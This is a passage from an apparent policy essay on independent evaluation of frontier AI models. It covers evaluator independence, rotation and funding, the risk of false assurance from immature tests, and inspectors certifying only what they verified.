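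METR has answered part of this criticism by publicly saying that Anthropic's August report understated how fast the company's research was accelerating. But a government can't rely on one evaluator's honesty as a safeguard. Several evaluators would help, and Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. Regular rotation would make close friendships less likely, though it would remove people just as they got to know a company well enough to notice something odd. The best remedy is probably for someone other than the developer to choose and pay the evaluators.

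False assurance is the hardest problem. An inspector could confirm that the right model took the test, that the training records matched and that every chip was accounted for, and still approve a dangerous model because the test was poor. Scher and Thiergart warn that the science of evaluation is at an early stage. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI company Hugging Face, said evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. Baker and colleagues distinguish between checking that a developer obeyed a technical rule and showing that the rule reduces the danger.

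Inspectors can avoid some of this by certifying only what they checked. For example, they could certify that the model they tested is the one the company is selling. This is a modest claim, but a government could rely on it and other researchers could build on it. If the company then advertises its model as independently certified safe, the inspector should be free to say publicly that this is untrue.
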